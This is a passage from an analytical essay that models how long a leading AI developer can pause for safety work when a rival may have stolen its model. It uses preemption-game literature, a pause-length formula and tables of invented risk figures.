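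These models treat the race as a single choice, whereas a leader can end its pause at any time. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies two firms that improve an invention in secret and must decide when to patent it. Improvements arrive at random. A firm that waits may have a more valuable invention later, but its competitor may patent first. Each firm patents once its invention passes a threshold, which falls over time because a competitor that has not yet patented has had longer to make progress. Firms still wait longer than they would if they could see each other's work.

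By the same reasoning, a leader should become less willing to extend a pause as the months go by. But those firms know that they have a competitor, and neither knows the other's progress. *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2010) models a player who does not know whether a competitor exists until the competitor moves and ends the game. This is closer to the leader's position, though a thief does know that the leader exists. The player waits almost as long as it would alone if competitors are very rare, but moves at about the earliest date when moving first brings any gain if they appear very quickly. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the monthly chance that a competitor appears exceeds the monthly growth in the reward.

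*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down or speed up AI development at any time. Full-speed development has a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g. Both firms risk disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of safety knowledge. A leader may do best by racing for a while and then pausing until its rival catches up, after which both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If the danger is low enough, firms will not keep to this slower pace.

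Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide its progress for L months gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its competitor responds, where g is the speed at which safety advances as a fraction of full speed. If g is one half, hiding progress for six months gives a lead of three months' progress. A thief that never releases its model can stay hidden for much longer. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is high enough, both firms can keep to the slower pace however long progress stays hidden, because neither would gain from racing even if it were never caught. This requires the rival to recognise the danger.

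### The usable lead after one theft

A simple calculation shows how long the leader can pause after a single theft. Suppose the race has a finish, such as a system powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. When the pause begins, the leader needs B more months of full-speed work to reach it. The rival stole the model d months before the pause and works at s times the leader's full speed, where s depends mostly on the rival's chips.

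1. The rival starts from the leader's model, so it needs B months of work at the leader's speed, or B/s months at its own.
2. It has already been working for d months when the pause begins, so it finishes B/s − d months later.
3. If the leader pauses for P months, it finishes P + B months after the pause begins.

The leader therefore stays in front only if P + B is less than B/s − d, and its longest safe pause is

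P = B(1/s − 1) − d

With B = 6, d = 1 and the earlier moderate estimate of s = 0.45, the longest safe pause is about 6.3 months. The next table gives the longest safe pause for other values, again with d = 1.

| Work left (B) | s = 0.20 | s = 0.45 | s = 0.62 | s = 0.80 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 months | 2.7 months | 0.8 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 23 months | 6.3 months | 2.7 months | 0.5 months | None |
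| 12 months | 47 months | 13.7 months | 6.4 months | 2.0 months | None |

A leader with more work left can pause for longer, because a slow rival falls further behind when there is more work to do. In the example at the start, the theft came a week before a five-month pause. With s = 0.45, the leader could still finish first if it had at least 4.3 months of work left.

The visible lead does not appear in the formula, because a rival that was six months behind and one that was two years behind would both now have the leader's model. Without a theft, if a rival needed V months to reach the leader's present model, the leader could pause for V + B(1/s − 1) months. If the two sides worked at equal speed, this would be V, which is roughly what the plans for a pause assume. Theft replaces V with −d, so a leader with a visible lead of six months, whose model a rival stole a month ago, can pause for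 seven months less than it thinks.

The calculation assumes that the leader made no progress between the theft and the pause. If the leader worked at full speed during those d months, the rival has an older model and more work to do. The longest safe pause is then (B + d)(1/s − 1), or about 8.6 months with the same numbers. Growth in compute matters less. If both sides' research capacity doubled every year, the longest safe pause in the original calculation would rise from 6.3 to 6.4 months.

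The speed s matters far more. A leader that thinks s is 0.45 when it is 0.62 will plan a 6.3-month pause when only 2.7 months are safe. The leader must also be prepared to fall behind. By the end of a 6.3-month pause, the rival would have completed 3.3 of the six months' work, and the leader would catch up only at the end of that work. The leader would also have to work at full speed throughout. If it worked at 80% speed to build its next systems more carefully, the longest safe pause would fall to 4.8 months.

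The nearest published calculation is by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, though it does not involve theft. Gan's follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has discovered. When the leader halts, the gap G closes at a rate of

a + δG

where a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that it can close each month by learning from the leader. The second term shrinks as the follower gets closer. That is how a follower six months behind can need a year to catch a leader that has stopped, as the AI Futures Project estimated for China. A follower with as much compute as the leader, also six months behind, would need only 4.4 months. Even without theft, the visible lead is a poor guide to how long a pause can last.

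After a theft the gap is zero, so Gan's catch-up time is also zero. Catch-up time measures when the follower draws level, whereas the formula above measures who finishes first. In one of Gan's scenarios, the follower overtakes a leader that has paused for 36 months, but the leader restarts and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If a temporary lead is enough for the rival to do lasting harm, for example by sabotaging the leader's data centres, then no pause is safe after a theft and the formula allows too long a pause.

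Gan's scenario is also much more favorable to the leader, because the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed when both have equally capable AI. With s = 0.13 and six months of work left, the leader could pause for about 39 months. Gan chose the settings to match guesses by the AI Futures Project, so 0.13 is no better established than 0.45.

### Weighing the risks with invented numbers

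A leader that does not know whether its model has been stolen has to compare what a pause would gain if the model is secure with what it would lose if a rival has the model. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Length of pause | Risk of catastrophe from the leader's own system | Chance that the rival finishes first, if it stole the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% |
| 3 months | 20% | 50% |
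| 6 months | 10% | 80% |

If the rival finishes first, the risk of catastrophe is 70%. If there was no theft, the leader always finishes first. Let q be the chance of theft, f the chance that a thief finishes first and r the risk from the leader's own system. The total risk is

total risk = (1 − qf) × r + qf × 70%

With a three-month pause and even odds of theft, the rival finishes first a quarter of the time, which contributes 17.5 percentage points. The leader finishes first the other three-quarters, which contributes 15 points, so the total is 32.5%.

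| Length of pause | No theft | Even odds of theft | Certain theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 43% | 46% |
| 3 months | 20% | 32.5% | 45% |
| 6 months | 10% | 34% | 58% |

A six-month pause is best if the chance of theft is below about 43%, and a three-month pause is best above that. With these numbers, racing is never the best choice, though if theft is certain, racing is only one point worse than a three-month pause.

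At even odds of theft, extending the pause from three months to six lowers total risk by 6 points because the leader's own system is safer if it finishes first, but adds 7.5 points because the rival is more likely to win. The first three months lower total risk by 15 points and add only 4.5. The extension does worse partly because the safety work gets less productive. Losing to the rival also adds more risk as the leader's system gets safer. With no pause, a rival's victory replaces a 40% risk with a 70% one, but after three months it replaces a 20% risk.

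Each chance that the rival finishes first rests on a guess about its speed, s. With B = 6 and d = 1, the rival beats a leader that does not pause if s is above 0.86, one that pauses for three months if s is above 0.60, and one that pauses for six months if s is above 0.46. The invented figures therefore suit a leader that thinks s is as likely to be above 0.60 as below it. A leader whose middle estimate was close to 0.45 would worry less about a long pause.

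The next table changes one part of the example at a time and gives the range of probabilities of theft for which each choice is best.

| Assumption | Six months | Three months | No pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Below 43% | Above 43% | Never |
| The rival's victory carries a 40% risk | Below 71% | Above 71% | Never |
| The rival's victory carries a 90% risk | Below 34% | 34–80% | Above 80% |
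| The rival is slower and finishes first 5%, 25% or 50% of the time | Below 57% | Above 57% | Never |
| Three months cut the leader's own risk only to 37%, and six months to 34% | Below 24% | 24–29% | Above 29% |

The speed of the safety work makes the biggest difference. If three months of research lower the leader's own risk by only three percentage points, pausing is better than not pausing only if the chance of theft is below about 29%. A leader with reason to expect slow progress, perhaps because people cannot check the research fast enough, should therefore worry much more about theft.

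The best length of pause also depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. If that victory carries the same 40% risk as racing, some pause is best whatever the chance of theft. Someone who thinks the rival's government would misuse an obedient AI could include that misuse in the risk and put the total closer to 90%.

A leader that cannot estimate the chance of theft might prefer the option whose worst-case shortfall from the best choice is smallest. In the original example, a three-month pause is at most 10 points worse than the best choice, and that happens if there was no theft. A six-month pause can be 13 points worse, and racing can be 30 points worse. This rule therefore favours a three-month pause, but it favours racing if the safety work is as slow as in the last row of the table.

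It would also help the leader to find out whether the model was stolen before choosing how long to pause. If it knew there had been no theft, it would pause for six months and face a 10% risk. If it knew there had been one, it would pause for three months and face a 45% risk. At even odds of theft, the average risk is 27.5%, five percentage points lower than under the best choice without that knowledge. A search for intruders is therefore worth a short delay if it has a good chance of showing whether a theft occurred.

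The leader can also reconsider during the pause. Suppose it initially puts the chance of theft at 50%, and a thief would have a 30% chance of being detected within three months. If no sign has appeared by then, the chance of theft falls to about 41%, just low enough to favour continuing to six months. The lack of signs is slightly reassuring because the leader, unlike the firms in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, does not know that it has a hidden competitor. However, if there is a thief, it has had three more months to make progress.

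### What the example leaves out

The example assumes a single theft. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that if espionage is possible, America's adversaries may keep pace with a US project to build superintelligence. Racing helps the leader less if the rival steals each new model. Suppose such a rival would finish first 60% of the time if the leader didn't pause, 70% if it paused for three months and 80% if it paused for six. A six-month pause would then be the best choice unless the chance of theft exceeded 77%.

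A rival can also catch up without the weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that less ambitious operations could still erase a substantial part of a developer's lead. The example also leaves out competitors that have stolen nothing, one of which might overtake a leader that paused for six months. The visible lead still matters because the leader's usable lead is only its lead over its closest rival. Searching for a thief would not help with a known competitor that is three months behind.

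The example also leaves out any danger from whoever finishes second. In Gan's results, if both countries pause for 24 months and the first to finish can then end the danger from the other, the total risk is 7%. If the other instead carries on with its own development, the risk is 79%. Unless the leader can stop or protect against the rival's system, finishing first is a much smaller advantage than the example suggests.

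The timing of a delay may matter as well as its length. When Gan assumed that the follower would race, a rule that slowed the leader whenever its monthly risk reached a ceiling raised the total risk from 80% to 97%. The rule caused most of its delay late in development, so the follower caught up when both systems were already very dangerous.

Publishing safety work can reduce the harm from losing to a rival, provided the rival uses the published methods. If those methods lowered the risk from a rival's victory to 60% after a three-month pause and 50% after six months, a six-month pause would be best as long as the chance of theft was no higher than 83%. Without publication, that limit was 43%.

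The rival may also be more cautious than the example assumes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when competitors are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A stolen model would let the rival catch up, which might remove its reason to hold back. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a larger known margin takes more precautions, and a thief that sees the leader pause knows that its own margin is growing. It could then spend some of its time on safety. If that lowered the risk from its victory to 40%, a six-month pause would be the best choice up to a 71% chance of theft.
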